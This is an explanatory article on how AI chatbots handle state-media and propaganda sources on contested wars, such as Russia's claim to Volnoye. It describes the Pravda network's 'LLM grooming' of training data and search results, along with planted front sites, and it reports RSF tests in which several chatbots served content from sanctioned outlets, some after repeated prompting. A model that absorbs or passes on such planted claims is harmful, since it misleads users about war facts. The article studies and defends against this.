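# How AI models should weigh sources on contested geopolitical events

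## How a chatbot answers a question about a war

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and most can also search the web while composing an answer. People ask them questions about wars and territorial disputes, such as who holds a town, how many soldiers died, or whose missile hit a building. Governments are often the first to publish this information, and sometimes the only ones, and they have a stake in the answers.

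Source provenance means who first made a claim, who passed it on, and who controls them. Chatbot developers have to decide how much it should count. They could bar outlets tied to governments, allow them if the answer names them, or ignore which outlet published a claim and check whether an independent source has confirmed it. Most of the research concerns Russia and, to a lesser extent, China, though every government at war makes claims of this sort.

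### From the question to the answer

In July 2026 the Russian Defence Ministry announced that its troops had "liberated" Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region, and the Russian state outlets TASS and Sputnik carried the announcement. Researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large whether Russia had taken the village. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the results and holds that the capture never happened and that no mainstream outlet covered it.

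Part of any answer comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Pretraining supplies background, such as the fact that TASS is a Russian state news agency, but not news of events later than the training data. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 English-language pages from one pro-Kremlin network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Developers filter such archives before training, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

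At this stage the publisher is still on record. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, identified articles by state outlets in a training corpus by matching web addresses alone, and a developer could use the same addresses to remove or label pages. After training, the model contains numerical weights shaped by all the pages together, with no file of pages to look up. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how much information about a page's publisher remains in the weights.

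For recent events, the system relies on retrieval, which means it looks up documents, usually by web search, and gives them to the model. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers. A good query can target particular sources, such as a Ukrainian statement or the maps of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American group that tracks the front line. A careless query can skew the results through spelling alone. For example, a search for Volnoye, the Russian form of a name that Ukrainian sources would ordinarily write as Vilne, will tend to bring up Russian pages.

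The order of the search results matters. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of how pages get into chatbot answers, found that ChatGPT consults 26 pages per question on average and cites three. Across 4,946 source lists, ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked eleventh to twentieth. Rank alone accounted for 26.8% of the choice, on a standard measure of fit, and adding all the study's other measures of the pages and their match to the question raised this only to 32.5%. The study is about marketing and looks at features such as brand pages and FAQ blocks, so the figures for war news may differ. If they are at all similar, the sources a chatbot cites about a war depend heavily on a ranking that need not reflect who owns a page.

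Ranking helps little in a data void, a topic on which a search finds little or no reliable coverage. Volnoye was one, and Claude noted in its answer that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, so the search results all relied on the same source.

The model then receives the pages and writes its answer. *CITECHOICE* (2026) describes a research replica of an AI search product, which gives an idea of the instructions the model follows. It must use only the page snapshots it receives, attach a source number to every factual sentence, and say what is missing if the sources fall short. A model can follow all of these instructions and cite TASS for a claim by TASS without telling the reader that TASS is a Russian state news agency.

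The links under an answer are also not a full list of what went into it. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, and its reviewers had to work out the sources from the wording of the answers. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Readers therefore depend on the answer's wording to learn where a claim came from. "The Russian Defence Ministry says it holds Volnoye" and "Russia holds Volnoye" can be based on the same page, but only the first identifies who made the claim.

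### Facts, legal status and framing

Who controlled Volnoye on a given day is a question of fact, even if the answer is that troops were fighting over it. The same is true of casualties and of who carried out a strike. Evidence is missing because the armies have the best access and the strongest motives to distort the truth. Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without relying on them. Russia does not routinely report its combat deaths, and *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* mentions that researchers at DFRLab have instead counted obituaries and similar notices on local Telegram channels. Facts of this kind that are unverified now may be settled in a week, so an answer also needs a date.

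Disputes over legal status are different because both sides may agree on every fact. Russia governs Crimea, but most states regard it as Ukrainian. Li and colleagues observe that Russian media stress control on the ground (de facto), while Ukrainian media stress internationally recognised title (de jure). A chatbot could answer "Russia" when asked who runs Sevastopol and "Ukraine" when asked whose territory it is under international law, and defend both answers. Further reporting would not change the second answer. A government's own outlet is an excellent source for what its legal claim is, but poor evidence that the claim is sound.

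Sources also differ in framing, the words they choose for an event nobody denies. In the articles that Li and colleagues compared, Russian state media wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia had "annexed" it. "Liberated", in the announcement about Volnoye, is also framing. A system could confirm with satellite images that Russian troops had entered the village and still pass on the ministry's view by repeating that word.

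A user who asks "Who controls this town?" may want to know which side holds it today, which state is its lawful sovereign, or whether the occupation is legitimate.

### What counts as state media

State media are news outlets that a government owns, funds or runs. The term is broad enough to cover both the BBC and RT. The research project State Media Monitor sorts outlets more finely, using three tests that it sets out in *The State Media Matrix*. The funding test is whether direct state support makes up at least half of the annual budget. The governance test is whether the government owns a majority of the outlet or appoints most of the board on political grounds. The editorial control test, which is the hardest to apply, is whether journalists can decide coverage for themselves. The combinations of results give seven levels. The examples below follow the 2025 ratings in Dragomir and Jasin's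 *Independence Under Siege* (2025) and, for Xinhua, the list that Li and colleagues used.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State Controlled | The state funds and runs the outlet and sets its editorial line | Xinhua (China) |
| Captured Public | The state owns or manages the outlet and uses that hold to shape coverage | Daryo.uz (Uzbekistan) |
| Captured Private | Private owners depend on government contracts or advertising, and coverage follows | Azam Media (Tanzania) |
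| Independent State Funded and Managed | The state pays and manages but does not interfere directly in coverage | Polish Television |
| Independent State Funded | The outlet relies on state money but governs itself and sets its own agenda | Teleradio-Moldova |
| Independent State Managed | The state owns or governs the outlet without being its main funder, and generally respects its autonomy | NHK (Japan) |
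| Independent Public | Funding and governance shield the outlet from government | KBS (South Korea) |

Of 606 outlets, Dragomir and Jasin placed 512 in the top three rows. Only 19 reached the bottom one.

These levels measure control over a newsroom, not the accuracy of its reports, and Li and colleagues expressly decline to judge whether the outlets they label are truthful. In 2025 the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, fell to State Controlled after the Trump administration took direct charge of it, while Polish Television and KBS moved up. Al Jazeera is also rated State Controlled. A developer who barred every outlet at that level would lose Voice of America and Al Jazeera along with Xinhua, and one who barred only the Russian and Chinese outlets would be using some criterion other than control.

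Ownership records also don't show which private outlets a government controls. State Media Monitor cites reports that the Hungarian government controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation, though the state officially owned none of them.

### Fronts, aggregators and copies

TASS, Xinhua and the BBC publish under their own names, which a model can use to identify roughly what kind of source it has. Covert fronts hide where their material comes from. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT—it's run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) describes Storm-1516, a Russian operation that plants false stories on hundreds of sites with names such as BostonTimes.org and SanFranChron.com. A Chinese counterpart is Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of public relations firms that, according to DFRLab, distribute Chinese state media in disguised form.

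A front organization can look like something other than a newspaper. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, for example, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned, has the name of a campaigning charity. A Mistral model used the foundation as its source for a false story about Ukrainian officials and cryptocurrency mining, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on research by the think tank Demos.

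Republished copies are even harder to catch with a list of banned addresses. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) searched for RT articles from within the EU, where RT is under sanctions, and found more than 3,019 links on 316 domains to identical or nearly identical text. Reddit had banned links to RT, so users linked to mirror sites. On YouTube, an automated voice read the articles aloud. Each copy drops the publisher's name, and a system that counts pages can treat the copies as agreement among hundreds of sources.

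Aggregators collect other people's material openly and in bulk, and they need not conceal where it came from. The French site of the largest pro-Kremlin aggregator lists the original source at the foot of every article, so a system that reads the whole page can identify it.

### The Pravda network

That aggregator is the Pravda network, which has no connection with the Soviet newspaper. The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes sites that write nothing of their own and copy from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions, often through machine translation. CheckFirst, a firm that has tracked the network for years, reports in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) that TASS and RIA Novosti are the state media it republishes most. CheckFirst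 also reports that VIGINUM linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea, and that the EU sanctioned the company in July 2025.

Accounts of the network's size usually give 150 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, for example, takes both figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The article figure matches an estimate in the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), which was not based on a count of 2024 articles. The researchers counted 48 hours of output from each of ten of the network's 97 sites in January and early February 2025, then scaled the average up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site supplied over half of the sampled articles. The sample missed the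 site aimed at the United States, which alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, and the researchers thought their total was too low.

CheckFirst has counted 6.8 million articles in 2025 and 15.05 million between June 2023 and late October 2026, on 88 sites in 47 languages. Subtracting 2025 and 2026 leaves about three million for June 2023 to December 2024, so the figure of 3.6 million is too high for 2024 and far too low for 2025. The number of sites depends on which ones are included, and VIGINUM's count of 193 included older portals for Russian and Ukrainian towns.

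Few people read the sites. The five that VIGINUM studied most closely averaged about 31,000 visits in November 2023. They ranked low in Google searches for general terms such as "France Ukraine" but ranked first for narrow queries about current events. Those searches predate today's chatbots, but chatbots tend to send the same kind of narrow, topical query.

The sites published so much for so few readers that the American Sunlight Project suggested their intended audience was machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that language models learn or retrieve it. In support, it cited the sites' lack of a search function, their unreliable scrolling, and their launch within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing is weak evidence, because VIGINUM traced sites on nearly the same template to April 2022 and related portals to 2013. Trying to attract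 search engines would also explain much of the design, and the American Sunlight Project acknowledges that the operators may simply want to saturate the web.

The intent behind another Russian operation is clearer. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions, describe plans for Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation. The plans for one project in Germany called for about 200,000 pages.

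Material from the Pravda network also reaches people and models through more trusted sites. In December 2023 an editor of French Wikipedia cited two of its articles on a page about a naval operation in the Red Sea. VIGINUM traced both articles to posts on pro-Russian Telegram channels, an origin that a reader of the footnote would probably miss. By March 2025 DFRLab and CheckFirst had found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The problem is smaller than that total suggests, because almost four-fifths of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedias, and most led to crimea-news.com, one of the network's old regional sites. VIGINUM had described those older sites as largely apolitical, with much about sport and festivals.

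The same researchers found 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts, that mentioned the network's sites. Most cited the sites to debunk a false claim or expose its Russian origin, and about 110 supplied counterevidence. Someone who only counted links would mistake those notes for endorsements.

### What an answer can do with a state's claim

An answer can repeat a government's claim as fact, attribute it, attribute and question it, or reject it. Mistral Large did all four when the Global Disinformation Index asked it the same question about the village of Volnoye eight times and got a different answer each time. One answer stated as fact that Russia had taken the village. Another attributed this to the source, with the words "according to the Russian Ministry of Defense". A third added that Russian claims of territorial control are sometimes exaggerated and suggested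 checking the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). A fourth said that the available sources contained no evidence of the capture and that ISW did not list Volnoye among recently captured settlements.

An answer that only attributes the claim to the ministry is true whatever happened in the village, since the ministry did make the announcement. But a reader who asked a yes-or-no question may well take it as a "yes". Some caveats are also more useful than others. Mistral's remark about exaggeration would fit any Russian claim, whereas Claude said it had looked for confirmation of this capture from Ukrainian officials, ISW and the mapping project DeepState and had found none.

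Rejecting a claim requires the most evidence. "No evidence that Russia took Volnoye" is a weaker statement than "Russia did not take Volnoye", and how strongly a lack of reports supports the second statement depends on which sources haven't reported the capture. Newspapers ignore most small villages, so their silence is weak evidence. Silence from a group that maps the front every day is stronger evidence, and it would be equally strong if the unconfirmed announcement had come from Kyiv.

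## The case for excluding state-linked outlets

If Anthropic had barred Russian state media from Claude's searches, Claude would have found no reports that Russia had captured Volnoye, and the user would not have seen the ministry's claim. Supporters of exclusion want chatbots to work this way because they think that some outlets exist to serve a government's war aims, and that a chatbot that uses these outlets lends them authority and sends them readers. They add that EU law already forbids distributing several of them.

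Supporters of exclusion don't think naming the source in the answer is enough. Demos tested five models with prompts based on stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, including one that Ukraine turns its dead soldiers into meat products. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026), Demos complained that the models treated such claims "as being legitimate parts of a debate". An answer that sets the foundation's story beside a denial from Kyiv may attribute both correctly and still leave the reader thinking there are two sides to weigh. Supporters would rather the search tool didn't return the foundation's page at all.

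### What the EU bans

The EU adopted its ban on 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Article 2f of its sanctions regulation prohibits "operators" from broadcasting any content from listed outlets or helping to broadcast it in any way. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) quotes EU governments' reasons for the ban. They held that Russia's leadership permanently controls the outlets, directly or indirectly, and used them for propaganda in support of the war. The ban is supposed to last until the aggression ends and the outlets stop their propaganda against the EU.

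The EU's ban first covered Sputnik and five editions of RT, Euronews (2022) reported when the EU's General Court upheld it in July 2022. By July 2024 it also covered the news agency RIA Novosti, the newspapers Izvestia and Rossiyskaya Gazeta, and several television channels, according to the fact-checkers at Science Feedback. *Defending Democracy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the state-owned news agency TASS remained fully accessible in the EU.

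The ban covered Sputnik but not TASS, so a chatbot could have complied with it and still relied on TASS to tell a user in Paris that Russia had taken Volnoye.

The law also differs between countries. RUSI reports that Lithuania and Estonia ban Russian outlets that are not on the EU list, while Norway and Switzerland adopted nearly all the other EU sanctions on Russia but not the ones on media. A company that excluded only what the law required would need different lists for Switzerland and France.

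### Whether the ban covers a chatbot's answer

The Court of Justice interpreted the ban broadly in July 2026. German prosecutors had accused three people of posting RT Germany videos on a blog on four occasions in 2023. The blog was free to read, but readers had donated about €60,000, and a German court asked whether people who live on donations can be "operators". The Court of Justice ruled that the word covers anyone "directly or indirectly responsible for making available or transmitting" the content to the public. Its press release, *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today* (2026), adds that neither profit nor the extent or duration of the broadcasting matters. In Germany the offence is punishable by three months to five years in prison.

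The European Commission's published guidance had limited "operators" to people engaged in a commercial or professional activity. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets 'operator' in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026), a barrister's note on the ruling, explains that the judges found the guidance non-binding and too restrictive. They also reasoned that an exemption for short broadcasts would let people distribute banned material in fragments.

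A company that runs a chatbot fits the court's description of an operator. It is less clear whether the chatbot's answers distribute an outlet's "content", and a case about videos on a blog doesn't settle that. Verbatim quotations are the most likely to count, since the words are RT's own and the judges' remark about fragments could apply to excerpts. Links could count too. Science Feedback reports that in May 2024 the Commission clarified that the ban extends to making sanctioned content available through search engines, although the German case shows that judges need not follow the Commission.

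Summaries are the case where it is least clear whether the ban applies. A paraphrase contains none of RT's sentences and resembles a newspaper report of RT's claims. But a user who asks for today's RT stories and gets a paraphrase of each has received most of what RT published. Commentators disagree about how the ban applies. The Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) says that AI platforms "don't breach sanctions directly" and calls for explicit guidance. The article predates the ruling on the German blog, which weakens its claim about sanctions but not its call for guidance.

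### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, is a separate law with different duties. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first generative AI service it had placed under the Act's strictest rules. These rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had passed 120 million in late 2025. The delay came partly from doubt over whether a chatbot is a search engine, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct users to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built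 into a social network, as Grok is.

OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's risks every year and before adding any function likely to change them significantly. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to civil discourse and public security. OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue, according to the research group EU DisinfoLab. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so these extra duties do not yet bind it as of early December 2026.

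None of these duties requires OpenAI to exclude particular outlets. It could respond to a risk assessment by blocking certain outlets, labeling them, or ranking them lower. The sanctions don't depend on the designation, so if they cover chatbot answers, they already cover those of every company operating in the EU, including Anthropic and Mistral.

### The Reporters Without Borders test

In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned Russian outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, they retrieved headlines, summarised articles, and supplied links and verbatim excerpts, without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Euronews reports that they sometimes provided this content after reading web pages that stated the outlets were under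 sanctions (*AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026).

Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted RSF's request at first but fulfilled it after RSF repeated it. Only Meta AI refused throughout, which RSF takes as proof that compliance is technically possible. OpenAI said it took the findings seriously and planned to "look more closely" at them.

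RSF wants Brussels to investigate whether OpenAI is violating its obligations to prevent systemic disinformation risks in ChatGPT, and to open infringement proceedings against the other companies' chatbots. It has also asked the EU regulator to treat conversational AI agents as "high risk", according to Euronews' *RSF denuncia que la IA elude las sanciones a medios rusos* (2026). The request about OpenAI seems early because the extra duties on systemic risk start in January. The sanctions on Russian media give RSF a firmer basis, at least for the links and verbatim excerpts.

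RSF's prompts named the outlets. Someone who asks for RT's headlines knows whose account they are getting, so the test is weak evidence of what happens when someone asks who bombed a hospital. It also makes compliance look easier than it would be. A chatbot can refuse a request that contains "RT", as Meta AI did, but it would also have to recognise RT's work under another name. The Insider reports that in a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, ChatGPT responses in three languages cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted.

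RT and Sputnik help readers get around the EU ban. *Catch Me If EU Can*, a paper by GMF's Alliance for Securing Democracy, examined the links that the outlets' official X and Telegram accounts posted in 2024. It found 308 that led to mirror sites, duplicate accounts or podcasts, with far more in German, Spanish, English and French than in Arabic, Serbian or Portuguese. Some of the podcasts do not mention Sputnik in their title or description, and one, *African Currents*, discloses who makes it only in the host's introduction.

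Internet providers have failed to enforce the ban even against the original sites. In ISD's tests in six countries, they failed to block blacklisted sites 76% of the time, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian media still reach EU audiences*. A chatbot company can exclude sites more easily because it controls the search tool and can remove an address for all its users at once. A supporter of exclusion could also argue that an incomplete list is still worth having if it removes the main sites and leaves only the copies to find.

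### How many readers chatbots send

The research group Insight News Media used figures from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, to estimate how many visits eight Kremlin-linked sites received from chatbot links between October and December 2025. Espreso reports a total of at least 300,000 visits, though the figures for each site add up to between 278,000 and 298,000.

| Site | Visits from chatbots | Main referrer |
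|---|---|---|
| rt.com | 98,400 | ChatGPT |
| ria.ru | 72,200 | ChatGPT |
| lenta.ru | 61,200 | ChatGPT |
| iz.ru | 22,100 | ChatGPT |
| rg.ru | 18,600 | ChatGPT |
| reseauinternational.net | 5,800 to 10,800 | ChatGPT |
| sputnikglobe.com | under 10,000 | ChatGPT and Claude |
| news-pravda.com | under 5,000 | Claude |

These numbers are tiny for the large sites. RT, for example, had more than 123 million page views in the same three months. Chatbots matter more to the small sites. Claude supplied close to 10% of the visits that came through links on other sites to news-pravda.com, part of the Pravda network.

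The estimate doesn't show how many of these readers were in the EU. Espreso breaks down each site's whole audience by country, and about three-quarters of the visitors to RIA Novosti and Lenta.ru were in Russia. If the visitors from chatbots were similar, most of them were Russians reading domestic news. The clearest European case is Réseau International, a pro-Russian French-language site whose audience is 80% French, and ChatGPT sent it only 5,800 visits.

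Clicks may also be the wrong measure, because they leave out users who are satisfied with a summary of an RT article and never visit RT. Supporters of exclusion worry most about these users.

### Wikipedia's deprecated sources

The volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a list of excluded, or "deprecated", outlets since 2017, when they agreed to stop using the Daily Mail, a privately owned British newspaper, because of its record of poor fact-checking and fabrication. Any editor can propose adding an outlet. Others then publicly debate examples of its errors, and an editor who took no part judges the consensus. Once an outlet is deprecated, the software warns anyone who tries to add a link to it. Editors can reopen a decision, and an article may still cite a deprecated outlet for uncontroversial facts about the outlet itself.

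RT and Sputnik are on the list, along with the Chinese state outlets CGTN and Global Times. But ownership doesn't determine which outlets are listed, since the same editors treat the BBC and Al Jazeera as generally reliable and allow TASS as a source for what Russian officials have said. They accept Xinhua for routine facts and for Beijing's official views, but not on subjects where the Chinese government has a reason to mislead.

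Wikipedia's system for judging outlets works partly because editors have time to consider citations individually. They may argue over an outlet for a month, and can decide that a particular citation is harmless, whereas a chatbot has only seconds to respond. The decisions also apply only to the English edition, while most of the links to the Pravda network that DFRLab and CheckFirst found were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions.

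### Who draws up the list

A chatbot company has no such community to argue over its sources, so it has to adopt an existing list or write its own. If it adopted State Media Monitor's State Controlled class, it would exclude Al Jazeera, which belongs to a Qatari state-funded network and maintains that it is editorially independent. Israel closed the network's offices in the country in May 2024, calling it a mouthpiece for Hamas. Israel has also kept foreign reporters from entering Gaza independently since the war began in 2023, and Al Jazeera already had one of the bigger teams there. A chatbot that excluded Al Jazeera would have much less first-hand reporting from Gaza and would depend more on the Israeli military's account of its own strikes.

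The rating of Voice of America's parent agency changed only in 2025, so a list that bars the outlet's whole website would also exclude decades of reporting from before the change. Any list based on who controls an outlet would therefore need dates as well as names.

Even labelling an outlet as state-linked can cause trouble. In April 2023 Twitter marked the American broadcaster NPR as "state-affiliated media", the label it used for RT and Xinhua, although NPR received only about 1% of its budget directly from the federal government. NPR stopped posting on Twitter. Twitter changed the wording and, within weeks, removed such labels from every outlet, including RT and Xinhua.

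Governments also keep lists of outlets, and those at war have an interest in which outlets are included. Ukrainian government bodies have compiled lists of media with clear ties to the Kremlin, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). In June 2024, Russia blocked 81 European outlets, including the news agency AFP, in retaliation for the EU's bans. The Ukrainian lists may well be accurate, and the Russian one plainly isn't a list of unreliable outlets, but a developer needs a test that can show this without relying on which side compiled each list.

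Defenders of exclusion can answer much of this by proposing a narrower list, based on proven deception. The developer would list outlets that repeatedly publish fabrications, hide who runs them or impersonate someone else. It would also publish the evidence for each entry and hear appeals. The list would exclude Storm-1516's fake American newspapers, but not Al Jazeera or Voice of America unless someone could prove such a record against them.

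The same test would also apply to governments that the EU list leaves out. According to EU DisinfoLab, the French site Next.ink reported that Israel's government set up a fake think tank and a fake peace group in the United States, with help from the communications agency Havas. Next.ink reported that the two groups were meant to plant content and that chatbots such as Perplexity have already cited it. A list of Russian and Chinese outlets would not include either organisation.

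EU DisinfoLab reports that NewsGuard has built a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, that draws only on sources the company rates as reliable. This excludes new state-linked front sites even before anyone has exposed them. It also excludes every honest local site that NewsGuard hasn't rated, and makes the chatbot depend on one company's ratings. Most developers would more likely start with a list of sites to block, which they could apply to training data or to search results, as researchers did in a trial with 191 sites.

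A list based on deception would have done little to keep out the claim about Volnoye, however, because TASS reported a real announcement under its own name. To exclude the claim, a developer would have to bar TASS for reporting what its government said, which news agencies in most countries do every day.

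## The case for using state sources with attribution and context

TASS reported the ministry's announcement that Volnoye had been captured. Supporters of attribution think a chatbot can use such reports safely if it names the ministry and tells the user that nobody else has confirmed the capture. The Global Disinformation Index accepts this even for sites under sanctions, if the answer clearly names the source and puts the claim in context, debunking it where appropriate. Naming the source lets readers look into it further. The group considers exclusion lists compatible with this approach and recommends them as a partial remedy.

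The main argument for attribution is that even a false government statement is evidence of that government's position. Some official statements are also good evidence of the facts, because they embarrass the government that makes them. After Ukraine struck a building full of Russian soldiers in Makiivka on New Year's Day 2023, the Russian Defence Ministry acknowledged 63 deaths and later 89, while Ukraine's military put the number at about 400. The Russian figure may have been too low, but there was little reason to think it was too high. A chatbot that ignored official Russian statements would have missed this minimum and had only the Ukrainian estimate.

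Governments are also sometimes the only source of urgent news. If an army orders a neighbourhood to evacuate, the army's announcement is the first report, and a resident who asks a chatbot about the order can't wait for a second source.

Excluding state sources also doesn't help users who have already seen the claim. Someone who reads on Telegram that Russia has taken a village may ask a chatbot whether it is true. If the answer doesn't mention Russia's announcement, the user can't tell whether the chatbot discounted the claim or never retrieved it. Attribution also means the developer doesn't have to rank governments, since the same rule applies to Kyiv, Moscow and Washington. A company in the EU would still have to consider the sanctions on RT before linking to it, but it can usually report what a Russian ministry said without that link.

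### How news agencies attribute claims

Agencies such as Reuters, AFP and the Associated Press sell their reports to newspapers and broadcasters with very different politics. When one side in a war makes a claim that their reporters haven't confirmed, they normally name whoever made it and tell readers whether anyone has checked it. Suppose the Ukrainian air force announces one morning that it shot down 52 of 60 Russian drones. A reporter could write this in three ways:

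- **As fact:** "Ukraine shot down 52 of 60 Russian drones overnight."
- **Attributed:** "Ukraine shot down 52 of 60 Russian drones overnight, the Ukrainian air force said."
- **Attributed, with its verification status:** "The Ukrainian air force said it shot down 52 of 60 Russian drones overnight. Russia has not commented, and no independent group has confirmed the count."

Naming the air force makes the sentence accurate, but air forces have a reason to exaggerate their successes, so readers also need to know whether anyone else has confirmed the number.

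After an explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City in October 2023, an early New York Times headline reported that an Israeli strike had killed hundreds of people, and attributed the claim to Palestinians. Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket, and American intelligence agencies later came to the same view. Six days after the explosion, the paper's editors wrote that the early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas and had not made clear that they could not immediately be verified. Readers came away with the wrong idea of how much anyone knew, even though the headline had named its source.

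The choice of verb also matters, because "said" is neutral, while "confirmed" endorses a statement and "claimed" suggests that the writer doubts it. A chatbot that writes that Kyiv "said" and Moscow "claimed" has favoured one side without giving any evidence.

A chatbot also has to say who originally made a claim. "According to TASS" is incomplete if TASS was quoting the Defence Ministry. "According to media reports" is worse, because it can make one official's claim sound like several independent reports.

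Chatbots shouldn't copy every phrase the agencies use. When Reuters writes that it could not independently verify a battlefield report, readers can assume that a newsroom with reporters and contacts tried to. A chatbot may have run only two searches. It would be more honest to list where it looked, as Claude did in its answer about Volnoye.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, which is organised around five values. Two of them bear on attribution, judging by the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Honesty and transparency includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening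 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An answer that names the ministry and gives the state of the evidence fits both values, though neither settles whether a model should read RT at all.

OpenAI had already revised the Spec in August to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Questions about wars often contain such premises. For example, "How many soldiers did Russia lose taking Volnoye?" assumes that Russia took the village.

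The Spec's most relevant rule in 2025 was "Assume an objective point of view", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the defaults in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under this rule, OpenAI asked models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. The rule had "user-level" authority, so users and developers could explicitly override it (OpenAI, 2025). A company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore tell it to argue one government's case, within OpenAI's other rules.

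The 2025 version also gave web pages and other search results no authority, so a model should ignore any instructions it finds in them. This would cover a planted page that tells chatbots to describe a village as liberated, but not a page that reports that troops liberated the village. The report is a claim rather than an instruction, so the model needs another way to decide whether to believe it.

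In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Unconfirmed wartime claims are often difficult cases.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude, which relies more on character and judgement than on rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be appropriately sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, and to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not commands. On contested questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and use neutral rather than loaded terms. By that standard, Claude should avoid adopting the ministry's word "liberated".

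AI models don't always behave as their developers specify. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

### Whether readers notice who is speaking

Attribution helps only if readers take it in. The closest evidence comes from social media, where YouTube began labelling state-funded outlets in 2018 and Facebook and Twitter followed in 2020. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) reports two online experiments on YouTube's label, which told viewers that the Russian government funds RT in whole or in part. The experiments included 580 American adults in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. Some participants watched an unrelated video. The rest watched an RT video about Russian interference in US elections, with no label, with YouTube's label below the video, or with the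 same words inside the picture for ten seconds at the start and end.

In April, YouTube's label for RT was in a grey box, and participants who saw it were no more likely than those who saw no label to know that the Russian state funds RT. YouTube then changed the box to blue. In July, 51% of participants with the blue label knew about the funding, about ten percentage points more than those without a label. When the label's words were inside the picture, 64% knew.

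The July video accused mainstream media of inventing stories about Russian interference, and it lowered trust in outlets such as CNN by 5% among people who saw no label. The blue label reduced this effect. When the words appeared inside the picture, trust was indistinguishable from trust among people who had watched a video about birdwatching. But the blue label also made people less trusting of news on social media and of any outlet they didn't often see, which would include many honest local ones.

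Twitter's labels did worse in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025), which showed 16 tweets to 2,555 American adults in May 2022. Six appeared under the name of Global Times, a Chinese state outlet that few participants had heard of. Depending on the group, these six carried Twitter's small grey tag for Chinese state media, the same tag with Serbia named instead, a tag that named no country, or no tag. In a fifth group, the false tweets carried a larger blue label that read "false information".

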